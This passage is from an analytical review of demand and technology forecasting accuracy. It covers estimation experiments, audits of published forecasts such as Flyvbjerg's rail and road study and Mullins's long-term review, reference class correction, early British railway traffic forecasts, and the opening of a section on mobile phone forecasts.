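Professionals who estimate their own kind of work provide a more realistic test. For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen paid seven teams from a large IT consultancy in Norway to estimate two of the company's projects. The teams knew nothing about the projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by listing its activities and adding up the hours. Because the hours are added rather than multiplied, an error in one activity's estimate doesn't change how much the others contribute to the total.

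On average, the bottom-up estimates were off by 23% on the larger project and 31% on the smaller one, compared with 45% and 55% for the top-down estimates. But two top-down teams remembered similar past projects and how long they had taken, and each came within 12%, better than the bottom-up average of 26%. The other five top-down teams were off by 67% on average. Top-down teams spent about a fifth of their discussion looking for comparable projects, but the company's database was so hard to search that every useful comparison came from someone's memory.

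Jørgensen concludes that companies should estimate bottom-up unless they have experience of very similar projects. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and the experiment may have favoured the bottom-up method, because participants already used it at work and had 90 minutes for it instead of 60. Jørgensen reports that two earlier tests of software estimates disagreed. Bottom-up estimates were more over-optimistic in one, while the other found a benefit in one of its two experiments. The most useful result is probably that breaking a project into activities was a good substitute for experience of comparable projects, though the two teams that had such experience didn't need the breakdown.

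Splitting a quantity into parts did not improve how well the teams judged their own uncertainty. With either method, the teams expected their ranges to contain the true figure 86% of the time, but the ranges contained it 43% of the time.

### Lists of steps

People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, and a popular remedy is to have them list its steps first. In an experiment by Kruger and Evans (2004), people who first listed everyone they had to buy presents for expected their Christmas shopping to take more days than those who did not. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that a list can also shorten the estimate, depending on what is on it.

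In one experiment, 152 students estimated how long it would take to format a dictionary entry in a word processor. Students who read that the job included adding italics and bold type, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than students who saw no list. Students who read that it included inserting phonetic symbols, which is slow, gave the longest. In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date. Those reminded about taking off their jogging clothes, at the start, gave longer estimates than those reminded about putting on the clothes they had chosen, at the end. The suggested explanation is that people imagine the steps after the one they have in mind in more detail than the steps before it. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference to their estimates.

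The students only imagined these tasks, so the experiments can't show which estimates were accurate, but they do show that the choice of parts changes the estimate of the same quantity. A forecaster of computing demand who lists video generation among the uses might well arrive at a higher total than one who lists spell-checking, even if they agree about everything else.

### Forecasts from past data

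In all the experiments above, the right answer already existed and participants had no past data to extrapolate. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas instead gave students and professional forecasters sales histories and asked them to forecast the next period's demand, either for a group of products as a whole or product by product. They designed the task to make both methods equally accurate if calculated ideally, so any difference would come from human judgment.

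Neither forecasting the total directly nor adding up forecasts for each product was more accurate in every case. People make random errors, and whether these affect the direct forecast or the summed one more depends on how the products' sales move together. People also overlook what they could learn about one product from another's sales. Suppose that lasting changes in demand affect two products alike, while daily fluctuations affect each separately. If both sell above forecast on the same day, the rise will probably last. People tend to miss this when they forecast each product separately, but the combined sales history already reflects it, so the direct forecast is more accurate.

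*Decomposition by Causal Forces*, by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, tested formulas instead of people's guesses, over longer horizons of up to ten years. The test covered 800 forecasts of 12 yearly series, including sales of personal computers, airline revenues and cigarette production. The idea was to split a series affected by opposing forces into parts that are each pushed in one direction. In the nine series where this was at least partly possible and the parts could be forecast reasonably well, splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half. It made little difference in the other three. This is the closest of these tests to a technology forecast, but its parts had measured histories of 16 years or more, which a new product lacks.

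The participants also had no reason to want a high answer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon offered one group cash prizes of up to $15 for accuracy, and this had no visible effect. A company raising money for a new network has a much larger incentive, and it favours high numbers. Splitting the estimate lets such a company spread its optimism over several assumptions. Raising each of five factors by 20% makes their product about 2.5 times as large, and no single assumption need look unreasonable. However, a sceptical investor can check five stated assumptions one by one, which is easier than judging a bare total. These experiments don't test which effect is stronger.

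## Audits that score many technology forecasts at once

Professional demand forecasters wait years to learn whether they were right, and many of them want demand to be high. Researchers have therefore compared large collections of published forecasts with what happened. Only one of these collections, which covers traffic on new railways and roads, consists entirely of bottom-up forecasts. The others contain forecasts of total sales, costs or the dates of inventions.

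William Ascher's *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978) covers fifty years of expert forecasts of national population, economic output, energy, transport and technology. Ascher, a political scientist, compared their errors and found that elaborate models did no better than simple methods. The forecaster's core assumptions about the setting, such as whether birth rates would keep falling, mattered most because the method only worked out their consequences. He also found that forecasters held on to core assumptions after the facts had changed. For example, population forecasters were still assuming low birth rates when the postwar baby boom was under way.

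An outdated assumption causes larger errors in a forecast for a fast-growing market than in a population forecast. If use grows by 30% a year, a forecaster relying on five-year-old data starts from a level that is too low by a factor of 3.7. Several factors in a forecast also tend to depend on the same core assumption, which pushes their errors in the same direction. However, Ascher's evidence comes mostly from forecasts of national totals and is weaker for single new products.

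### Rail and road traffic

A standard traffic forecast is built bottom-up from estimates of how many trips the households in each district will make, where they will go, what share of trips will be by car, bus or train, and which routes people will take. For a new railway, the share of travellers who switch from driving to taking the train is an adoption rate.

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared the traffic forecast when authorities decided to build with the actual traffic in the first year of operation, for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. The average overestimate was 106%, so the typical line carried about half the passengers expected. Roads carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than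 20% and a quarter by more than 40%. Accuracy did not improve over the 30 years the projects span.

Part of the difference between rail and road errors is probably technical. Most drivers on a new road already drive on the old ones, whereas a railway has to attract its passengers. But planners and researchers explaining the rail errors also often blamed deliberately slanted forecasts. A high passenger forecast helps a railway get public money, and a road that is already congested depends less on a high forecast for its funding.

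Judging forecasts by first-year ridership makes them look worse for lines that gain passengers slowly. The sample also includes only projects that were built and measured. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suspected that projects with good data were also better run, in which case the true errors would be larger than those in the sample.

### Growth markets and new products

Companies with a new product to sell have a similar motive. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the 1989 book *Megamistakes*, marketing professor Steven Schnaars surveyed forecasts of growth markets in dozens of corporate studies and business magazines and found that only about 20% proved accurate. Goodyear's moving sidewalks, for example, were supposed to be a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

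Some of these forecasts were bottom-up. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a set of long extracts on the website LessWrong, includes a 1969 study for the telephone company AT&T that forecast 3 million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion, or about $1,670 per phone. The estimates of phone numbers and revenue per phone failed for the same reason: customers admired the product but would not pay for it.

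Other forecasts correctly picked a successful product but expected it to succeed years earlier than it did. In 1968, when businesses had 4,000 fax machines in use, an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, after prices had fallen and the machines had become much faster. Schnaars counted this as a case of bad timing, and judging such cases more strictly or leniently would change the success rate. The 20% also covers only forecasts that companies and magazines thought exciting enough to publish, so it isn't a success rate for market forecasts in general.

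One way to restrain such enthusiasm is to assume that a new product will spread as an older one did. Forecasters usually do this with the Bass model, which divides buyers into innovators, who decide alone, and imitators, who respond to the number of people who already own the product:

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

where Y is the number of owners so far, m is the saturation level, and p and q measure the strength of innovation and imitation. The forecaster takes p and q from an analogous product and estimates m separately, from a survey or a census. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting*, tested this on 21 electronic products that reached the American market after 1995, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. Their analogies were 23 earlier products. The error is the average miss in yearly sales, as a percentage of the product's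 mean yearly sales:

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The best single analogy, picked afterwards | 30% |
| The five most similar products | 53% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53% |
| The most similar product | 65% |
| One earlier product picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69% or 103%, depending on the source |

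The researchers judged similarity on 13 attributes, such as price and portability, but did not do significantly better with the closest match than with a random one. Averaging several analogies helped, though five or six gave nearly all of the benefit. The newer products also spread faster than the older ones. A regression that predicted q from the products' characteristics was 0.26 too low on average, when most values of q lie between 0 and 1.

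These errors are understated because Goodwin and colleagues took the market size, m, from each product's actual sales. In effect, they tested only forecasts of the speed of adoption, as if the forecaster already knew how large the market would become.

Once a product has a sales history, statistical models can also forecast its sales. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, gathers chip companies' experts twice a year to forecast sales. *Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared the experts' forecasts with those of statistical models for 110 categories of chips between 2018 and 2023. When the models had data only up to the end of the previous quarter, the best one's average absolute error was 17% larger than the experts'. When the models also had data for the first month of the quarter being forecast, the best one's error was 28% smaller than the experts'.

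The experts meet halfway through the quarter, so they probably know their own companies' sales for that month, but the figures for the whole market come out together with their forecast. Which comparison is fair depends on how well they can infer those figures beforehand. They also see orders and customers' plans, which sales histories don't contain, but this advantage probably shrinks as forecasts reach further beyond existing orders. The test covers only forecasts for one quarter ahead, and only totals that the experts agree on in a meeting, so it is poor evidence about bottom-up forecasts for the next decade.

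### Predictions with a date

Most collections of technology forecasts concern events, such as the first use of a new weapon or the arrival of a cheaper material. They show whether forecasters pick the right technologies and years, but give no forecast ratio for demand.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting, marked the same list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses would have raised his score to 74%, so the success rate depends a great deal on how strictly the marker judges.

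The panel's scores varied more by field than by grader. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the higher accuracy to steady trends of falling cost and rising capability that were already visible in 1967. Schnaars likewise identified computers as the only industry where the most optimistic forecasts kept coming true. These findings concern capability and the size of the whole industry, and individual computing products still failed. In 1984, analysts expected the computerphone, a telephone with a built-in personal computer, to become a $1 billion market within a few years, but it never did.

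A larger scoring programme began at the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) coded about 300 forecasts by nine attributes, including the field, the type of publication and the country of origin. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, and forecasts with shorter horizons or quantitative methods did better. Events forecast by expert panels were the most likely to happen, but quantitative methods predicted timing more accurately. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

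A 2012 extension reached a similar conclusion about method and horizon. Its researchers extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). They could verify only 1,055 of these, so it is unknown whether the other half would have scored the same.

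*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, scored forecasts of ten years or more. It covered 435 verified forecasts, on subjects from population to space technology, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had a margin of three years. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for formal models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic ones 18%.

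Unlike the earlier studies, this one found no effect of horizon. The scoring rule may explain that, since it allows a thirty-year forecast a margin of nine years. The comparison of methods is also weak. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND, so the result for expert forecasting depends almost entirely on that study. Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but only tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. The experts succeeded 17% of the time once outliers were removed, which is no evidence that they did better than guessing.

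Mullins's data also weaken the claim that experts are the best judges of whether an event will happen. Only a third of the events the experts forecast had a recorded date of occurrence, compared with two thirds of the events forecast from numerical trends. The expert-forecast events that did occur came six years earlier, on average, than the experts had said.

The finding that forecasts err equally in both directions needs a similar caution, because a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 236 had one. Most of the other 187 presumably predicted events that had not happened. These are the most extreme cases of forecasting too early, and the average leaves them out. The finding therefore holds for technologies that arrived, but understates how early the forecasts were as a group.

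Not every audit finds a poor record. In Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, experts gave forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. Armies plan and buy such equipment over decades, so forecasters can often base their predictions on programmes that have already begun. Forecasters of consumer demand have no such published plans to use.

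### Energy technologies, where forecasts ran too low

The best-known underestimates are of solar power. The reference scenario in the IEA's 2009 *World Energy Outlook* projected that world solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The scenario implied growth of 12% a year, while actual growth was about 40%. Later editions started from the higher capacity but still projected roughly flat yearly installations, an example of the persistence of old assumptions that Ascher had described.

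The IEA's scenario assumed that governments would keep existing policies, but several introduced generous subsidies, which explains part of the error. The forecast came from a model of the whole energy system, not from a bottom-up count of households and panels. In that model, how much of each source gets built depends largely on its cost and the policies that favour it.

In a 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers compared forecasts of energy technology costs with actual costs in 2019. They generated the forecasts as of various past dates, ten years or less ahead, using surveys of experts and four kinds of statistical model. The median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, which included solar panels, wind and nuclear power, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the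 European Commission's research service. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The sample is small, with six technologies and one final year, and a single unusual decade of falling prices could account for much of the result.

Most cost models of this kind use a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the cumulative installed amount doubles. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a review in which estimates of that percentage for solar power range from 10% to 47%, with a mean of 23%. After five doublings, the cost would be 59% of its starting level at the low estimate, 27% at the mean and 4% at the high estimate. A demand forecast that takes its price from such a curve is subject to this uncertainty as well as uncertainty about how buyers respond.

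Energy forecasts have erred in both directions. Gambhir and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated the fall in the cost of offshore wind but overestimated it for nuclear power. They suggest that the forecasting methods gave too little weight to policy support, market growth and industry experience, all of which favoured wind. An audit would therefore make forecasters look too cautious about technology if it covered only solar panels, and too optimistic if it covered only nuclear power.

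Wagenvoort based forecasts on a broader record of 120 historical growth curves, covering centuries of technologies. Forecasts made from parts of these curves gave ranges that contained the outcomes about as often as they should. But Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve, which excludes products that failed early. The method also gives very wide ranges. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000.

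### Why the audits disagree about direction

Rail forecasts ran far too high, road forecasts slightly too low, and solar forecasts far too low, while predictions of inventions erred in both directions. No single correction would improve all of them. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from who made the forecasts and which technologies each audit included.

Promoters' forecasts have the clearest bias, which is upward. This group includes the rail projects, even though most were public, because the authorities that commissioned the forecasts often wanted to build the lines. Public bodies with nothing to build have a mixed record. The EIA's forecasts of total energy use were off by a few per cent on average, while the IEA's solar scenarios were several times too low. Independent analysts have erred in both directions. Kahn and Wiener expected too much too soon, and the experts on energy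 costs expected too little. Independent analysts have less motive to exaggerate, but they can still rely on outdated assumptions.

The choice of technologies affects an audit's result even when the forecaster is unbiased. Suppose someone forecasts that each of ten new products will sell 30 million units, and eight sell 5 million while two sell 130 million. The average is 30 million, but eight forecasts were six times too high and two were more than four times too low. Forecasts will therefore tend to look too high in an audit of famous flops and too low in an audit of technologies that everybody now owns. Schnaars's list contains many flops, whereas Goodwin's products all had years of recorded sales and solar power became one of the great successes in energy.

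The defence and Open Philanthropy samples come closest to avoiding this problem, because the researchers tried to extract every usable forecast from each document. But they scored forecasts of dates, not quantities. No audit here applies that kind of sampling to bottom-up demand forecasts for new technologies.

### Correcting a forecast with a reference class

Forecasters whose errors have been consistent can adjust for them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in the 1970s that people should correct their judgment with the record of similar cases, and Flyvbjerg later turned this into a procedure for infrastructure. The forecaster chooses a reference class of comparable past projects, works out how far the forecasts for those projects missed, and shifts the new forecast accordingly.

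If a planned railway is forecast to carry 20 million passengers in its first year, the average ratio of actual to forecast passengers in Flyvbjerg's rail sample, 0.49, reduces the forecast to about 10 million. The ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so roughly two lines in three would carry between 4 and 15 million passengers. The method doesn't require a theory of why earlier forecasts failed. Official British guidance has used it for costs since 2004. That guidance raised a rail project's budget by 40% to give it a 50% chance of being sufficient, and by 57% to give it an 80% chance.

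The correction works only while forecasters keep making the same errors. A promoter who knows that reviewers will halve the passenger forecast can double it beforehand, and the old ratios then no longer apply.

A more basic objection is that somebody has to choose the class. A guided busway has its own track, as a railway does, but runs buses, which also use ordinary roads. The rail class would adjust a forecast of 20 million passengers to about 10 million, and the road class to about 22 million, so a promoter will prefer the road class. New electronic products pose the same problem. In the 1990s, researchers asked managers who were forecasting subscriptions whether satellite television would spread like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, but colour television was also a defensible choice.

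Goodwin found that averaging five or six analogies worked better than looking for the perfect one, and that it mattered little how the researchers picked them. But all 23 candidates were consumer electronics, so the test didn't cover the most important choice, which is what class of products to compare with. It can't settle whether a new computing product belongs with the computer industry, where bold forecasts came true, or with the picture telephone. The rise in q also shows that even a sensible class can go out of date.

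A narrower class has more relevant members but fewer of them. With a standard deviation of 0.28, the average ratio of 25 railways is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.06, and the average of four by 0.14. A forecaster who splits a class until only close matches remain will often get an average that could easily be due to chance. It is safest to choose the class before looking at its results and to publish the answer for the next most plausible class as well. If the two answers differ by a factor of two, as they do for the busway, the forecast is at least that uncertain.

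## Railway traffic estimates in Britain, 1832 to 1850

The promoters of Britain's first railways had almost no earlier lines to compare theirs with. When a company asked Parliament in 1832 for permission to build a line from London to Birmingham, it had evidence from only two working railways, so it forecast its revenue bottom-up. Railway companies needed an Act of Parliament to make landowners sell, and committees examined the forecasts while rival companies paid experts to attack them. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reconstructs these forecasts from parliamentary papers, newspapers and company reports, and compares them with what the railways earned. Odlyzko found only two earlier systematic comparisons.

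### The traffic takers' method

Contemporaries called the forecasters traffic takers. Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham company, devised their method for the 1832 hearings, and it soon became standard. Observers stood at chosen points on the roads for two weeks, day and night, and counted coaches. They assumed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. The traffic takers then doubled the passenger count, because they expected a railway to create new travel, and multiplied it by the distance and the fare, usually two pence a mile (a pound was 240 pence).

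If 20 four-horse coaches a day carried 200 people along a 30-mile road, the forecast would double that to 400 railway passengers a day, or 4.4 million passenger-miles a year, worth £36,500. For goods, traffic takers counted only what already moved some distance by road in the railway's direction, priced it at the lower railway rate and did not double the amount.

The assumption that a railway would double coach travel was the weakest factor in the estimates. About 450 people a day had travelled by coach between Liverpool and Manchester, and less than two years after the railway opened in 1830 it carried 1,050 or 1,200 a day, depending on the count. The London and Birmingham's secretary, Richard Creed, concluded that a railway would attract at least twice as many people as the coaches did. Parliament passed the company's bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. The only other evidence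 came from the Stockton and Darlington Railway, where travel had grown at least twentyfold, but from a single coach carrying three or four people a day.

The estimate of running costs was based on even less evidence. The engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway assumed they would be 33% of revenue, mainly because that was the most common figure in other companies' submissions.

### The forecasts of the 1830s

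A boom in railway shares in 1835 and 1836 produced dozens of these forecasts. The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 estimates for six prominent lines, which held about a sixth of the capital in British railways, with their results in 1843:

| | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 2.04 |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 0.90 |
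| Goods revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 0.66 |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £841,000 | 0.80 |
| Profit | £585,000 | £520,000 | 0.89 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.44 |

The forecast ratios for the revenue of individual lines ranged from 0.60 to 1.06. Most of the shortfall in returns came from engineers underestimating costs. If the lines had cost what the engineers expected, profit in 1843 would have been 9.1% of capital. Investors still did fairly well, because government bonds paid only about 3% and railway dividends kept rising. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, therefore counts the boom of the 1830s as a financial success, though promoters had promised 10 to 15%.

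The revenue ratio of 0.80 is not directly comparable with the average of 0.49 for modern rail projects, because the modern figure is for the first year of operation and these six lines were well established by 1843. The date matters because traffic takers forecast one jump when the railway opened and a constant level afterwards. If revenue keeps growing, a constant forecast that is too high at first will eventually be right and then too low. The London and South Western Railway, which opened along its full length in May 1840, is an example. Its promoters had forecast revenue of £344,285 a year.

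| Year to June | Revenue of the main line | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | £267,000 | 0.78 |
| 1842 | £294,000 | 0.85 |
| 1843 | £316,000 | 0.92 |
| 1844 | £331,000 | 0.96 |
| 1845 | £350,000 | 1.02 |
| 1846 | £373,000 | 1.08 |

Odlyzko finds that the 1830s forecasts were accurate to within 5 to 10% and calls this astounding, but the figure holds only around 1845. That year suits a study of investors, who were then deciding whether to put money into new lines. It is too favourable a test of the forecasters, who had expected to be right within a year or so of opening. Their forecast for the London and South Western was off by about a fifth in the first full year, and the line reached the forecast level four to five years late.

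The shortfall was more excusable on one of Reed's lines, the Birmingham and Gloucester. It earned only 60% of its forecast in 1843, but its promoters had planned it as part of a route to Bristol. When another company opened the rest of the route, traffic rose by 67% in a year.

### How the errors cancelled

The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway came closest to its forecast. In 1838 its promoters told Parliament to expect £82,600 a year from passengers, and in the year to June 1845 it earned £82,300. None of the factors behind the total was right. The figures for the first half of 1843 show this:

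| Factor | 1838 forecast | First half of 1843 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers in six months | 170,711 | 256,108 | 1.50 |
| Average trip | 29 miles | 23.3 miles | 0.80 |
| Revenue per passenger-mile | 2 pence | 1.31 pence | 0.66 |
| Passenger revenue in six months | £41,300 | £32,600 | 0.79 |

The errors in fares, distances and passenger numbers cancelled only in part, since the three ratios multiply to 0.79, though Odlyzko writes that the first two almost exactly made up for the third. The January-to-June figures leave out the busy summer, which may explain some of the gap, but growth over the next two years must have closed much of it. The match of 1845 therefore also depended on a fourth error, the assumption that traffic would not grow.

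Odlyzko attributes the match to luck, but some of the offsetting errors were connected. Railway managers' experiments with fares suggest a price elasticity of about 1. A fare 35% below the forecast would then have raised passenger numbers by about half, enough to explain the whole excess over the forecast. Doubling the coach traffic may therefore have given a roughly correct forecast for a fare of two pence a mile. Short trips probably also contributed to the offset, since people who boarded at intermediate stations raised the number of passengers and lowered the average distance.

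Most other lines missed their forecasts in the same directions but by different amounts. By 1845 the average fare in Britain was only about 10% below two pence a mile, while trips were often little more than half as long as forecast. Promoters had expected most people to travel the full length of a line, but the average journey was about 15 miles. Few people at the time understood how local the traffic was or that it would keep growing. Odlyzko (2016) argues that a central planner in the 1840s would therefore probably have designed an even less efficient network than competing companies did.

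The errors did not always cancel out. The Glasgow, Paisley, Kilmarnock and Ayr Railway earned only 64% of its 1837 forecast in 1844–45. Measured accuracy also depends on which forecast is compared with the results. In October 1830, the promoters of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway expected only £17,600 a year from passengers, less than a quarter of what the line eventually earned. By December they expected £48,000, probably because the new Liverpool and Manchester line had published its first receipts.

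### The belief that the forecasts had been cautious

By 1845 almost everyone, including critics of railway investment, believed that traffic had exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts. Passenger numbers had done so but revenue had not, and people used the word "traffic" for both. Samuel Smiles, then the secretary of a railway company, published figures for 13 lines on which passenger numbers in 1846 were 2.3 times the forecasts and goods tonnage 2.5 times, but he did not give the revenues.

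In the December 1835 edition of a book, the popular science writer Dionysius Lardner advised investors to expect twice as many passengers as the coaches carried. He raised this to three times in the next edition, six months later, and to four times in a lecture in August 1836. George Porter, the government's leading compiler of statistics, repeated the fourfold figure in a standard reference book. Promoters could then present their own forecasts as conservative because they assumed only a doubling.

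Costs and dividends suggest that a typical British railway's revenue around 1845 was close to what promoters had forecast. Promoters of 19 lines that Parliament approved in 1836 had forecast an average profit of 11.7% of cost, with running costs at a third of revenue. This required about £17.50 of revenue a year for every £100 of estimated cost. Around 1845, a typical line had cost nearly twice its estimate, spent 42% of revenue on running costs and paid a dividend of about 5%. A line estimated at £100 that cost £200 would therefore have made £10 of profit on about £17.20 of revenue. If revenue had been double the forecast, the dividend would have been about 10%.

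Odlyzko found no sign that anyone published this calculation. Dividends and share prices were easy to find in the railway press, but the old forecasts survived mostly in parliamentary papers and newspapers from the 1830s. Railway managers had good reason to advertise passenger numbers. The canal and coach owners who had once attacked the forecasts had mostly given up, and many landowners now wanted a railway because it raised the value of their land. Investors worried about whether the country could afford to build so many lines, not what the lines would earn afterwards. In May 1845 *The Times* reported that a witness had shown a parliamentary committee tables in which forecast and actual traffic were nearly the same, but the report had no visible effect.

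Traffic takers projected profits of about 7% for the lines of 1845, but many investors mistakenly believed that such forecasts were too low, so they treated 7% as a minimum and hoped for 10%. The belief outlasted the crash. The historian Colin Robertson repeated it in a study of early Scottish railways, though the two lines for which he gives both forecast and actual earnings earned 7% and 36% less than forecast.

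### The boom of the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1846 Parliament authorised about 8,000 miles of new railway, more than three times the length open in 1845. Companies had opened about half of it by the end of 1850. Odlyzko estimates the revenue shortfall on these lines from aggregate figures, because mergers had muddled the accounts of individual companies.

Traffic takers expected the lines authorised in 1845 to earn 11.4% of their construction cost each year. At the estimated £20,000 a mile, 4,000 miles would then earn £9.1 million. All British railways earned £12.7 million in 1850. If the older lines' revenue had grown from about £6 million in 1845 to £6.7 million, the new lines earned at most £6 million, and the ratio of actual to forecast revenue was 0.66. If the new lines earned £5 million, which Odlyzko thinks more likely, the ratio was 0.55. Odlyzko also believes the shortfall would have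 exceeded 50% if companies had built all 8,000 miles, which they did not.

There is good evidence that the shortfall was large, since mileage and total revenue come from government statistics, but its exact size depends on the guess about the older lines. Judging the forecasts by 1850 alone is also harsh, because nearly two thirds of the new mileage in service that year had opened in 1848 or later. Some of the shortfall probably arose because new lines took time to build up traffic, as the London and South Western had earned only 78% of its forecast in its first full year. Forecasting may therefore have worsened less between the 1830s and the 1840s than a comparison of 0.66 with the near-perfect scores of 1845 suggests.

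But several forecasts for the new lines could also count the same passengers. Suppose a traveller went by coach between two towns 100 miles apart, and one company proposed a railway along the middle 40 miles. Its traffic takers would usually assume that the traveller would switch to the train for those 40 miles. A second company proposing a line along a parallel road and a third with a roundabout route would count the same traveller. Each forecast might be reasonable if the other lines were never built. Committees often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing schemes, and they usually said they had not.

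Double counting did little harm in the 1830s, when there were fewer lines and most passengers made short trips that a distant railway could not take. In the 1840s companies built lines close together. The promoters of a branch to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, forecast £20,000 a year, but it earned £10,557. A shareholders' committee blamed the shortfall on two other lines to the town.

Other errors also inflated the estimates. Some traffic takers tripled the coach traffic instead of doubling it, or added travellers who had not gone by coach. There were stories of people driving the same sheep back and forth past an observation point to raise the count.

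Odlyzko tests for double counting by applying the method once to the whole country. Porter had used the 1834 records of a tax on coaches' licensed capacity to estimate that people travelled 358 million miles a year by coach, with three fifths of the seats full. Doubling this and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million. Adding Scotland and subtracting travel on roads that the planned railways would not replace leaves the total at about £6 million. Goods would add about £3 million at the 1845 ratio of goods to passenger traffic. The method therefore gives about £9 million a year for all of Britain's railways, while the traffic takers' separate forecasts, together with the revenue of the older lines, came to at least £24 million.

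Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so £9 million was not an upper limit on spending. The economy had grown, and goods traffic had grown much faster than the method allowed for. The calculation still shows that, by their own method, the separate forecasts could not all be right. Double counting is the most likely explanation, but Odlyzko infers it from the totals and has not traced how many forecasts included the same passengers.

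At least one contemporary tried a check of this kind before most of the money had been spent. In October 1846 Lardner calculated in the *Edinburgh Review* that 9,000 miles of new railway would have to earn £27 million a year to pay investors the usual 5%. That would require 153 million passengers a year, when the existing lines carried 34 million. Lardner drew no conclusion from the calculation, and only one British reviewer or editor seems to have noticed its importance.

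Parliament stopped requiring traffic estimates. Faced with hundreds of railway bills in 1846, the House of Commons decided that its committees were spending too much time on them, and from 1847 promoters no longer employed traffic takers. William Chaplin, the chairman of the London and South Western, told shareholders that the rapid growth in passengers on a new branch showed that such evidence had hardly been needed. Ten years earlier Chaplin had estimated the coach traffic on the main line's route, and the railway's revenue in 1845 came within 2% of the forecast based on that estimate.

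Railway shares fell to their lowest level of the decade at the end of 1849. The traffic takers' forecasts had implied that the industry's revenue would reach £24 million in 1850 or 1851. Revenue passed that figure in 1859, eight or nine years later, when about 10,000 miles were open, roughly the length of network the forecasts had covered.

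## Forecasts of mobile phones and connected devices

The best-known forecast of mobile phone use was far too low. In the early 1980s AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, had an estimate that 900,000 people in the United States would subscribe to a cellular phone service in 2000. RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008) puts the actual number at 97 million and WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* at 109 million, probably because one is a mid-year count and the other a year-end count. The actual number was therefore 108 to 121 times the estimate. In 2010 and 2011 the network equipment makers Ericsson and Cisco forecast 50 billion connected devices for 2020, but there were about 22 billion, or 0.43 times the forecast.

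Each total is the number of people multiplied by the average number of devices per person. Population forecasts are accurate over such periods, so almost all of the error was in the number of devices per person. The forecast of 900,000 implied that about 0.3% of Americans would have a mobile phone in 2000. There were actually 35 to 39 subscriptions for every 100 people that year.

### Who forecast 900,000 subscribers

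Accounts of the forecast agree on the number, the year 2000 and the connection with AT&T, but not on who produced it. The oldest, the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* (August 1993), credits an unnamed consultant. A year or so later, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credited Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Covell's company history *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc* describes projections that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found them in 1981. WatersTechnology credits the consultancy McKinsey and dates the forecast to 1980.

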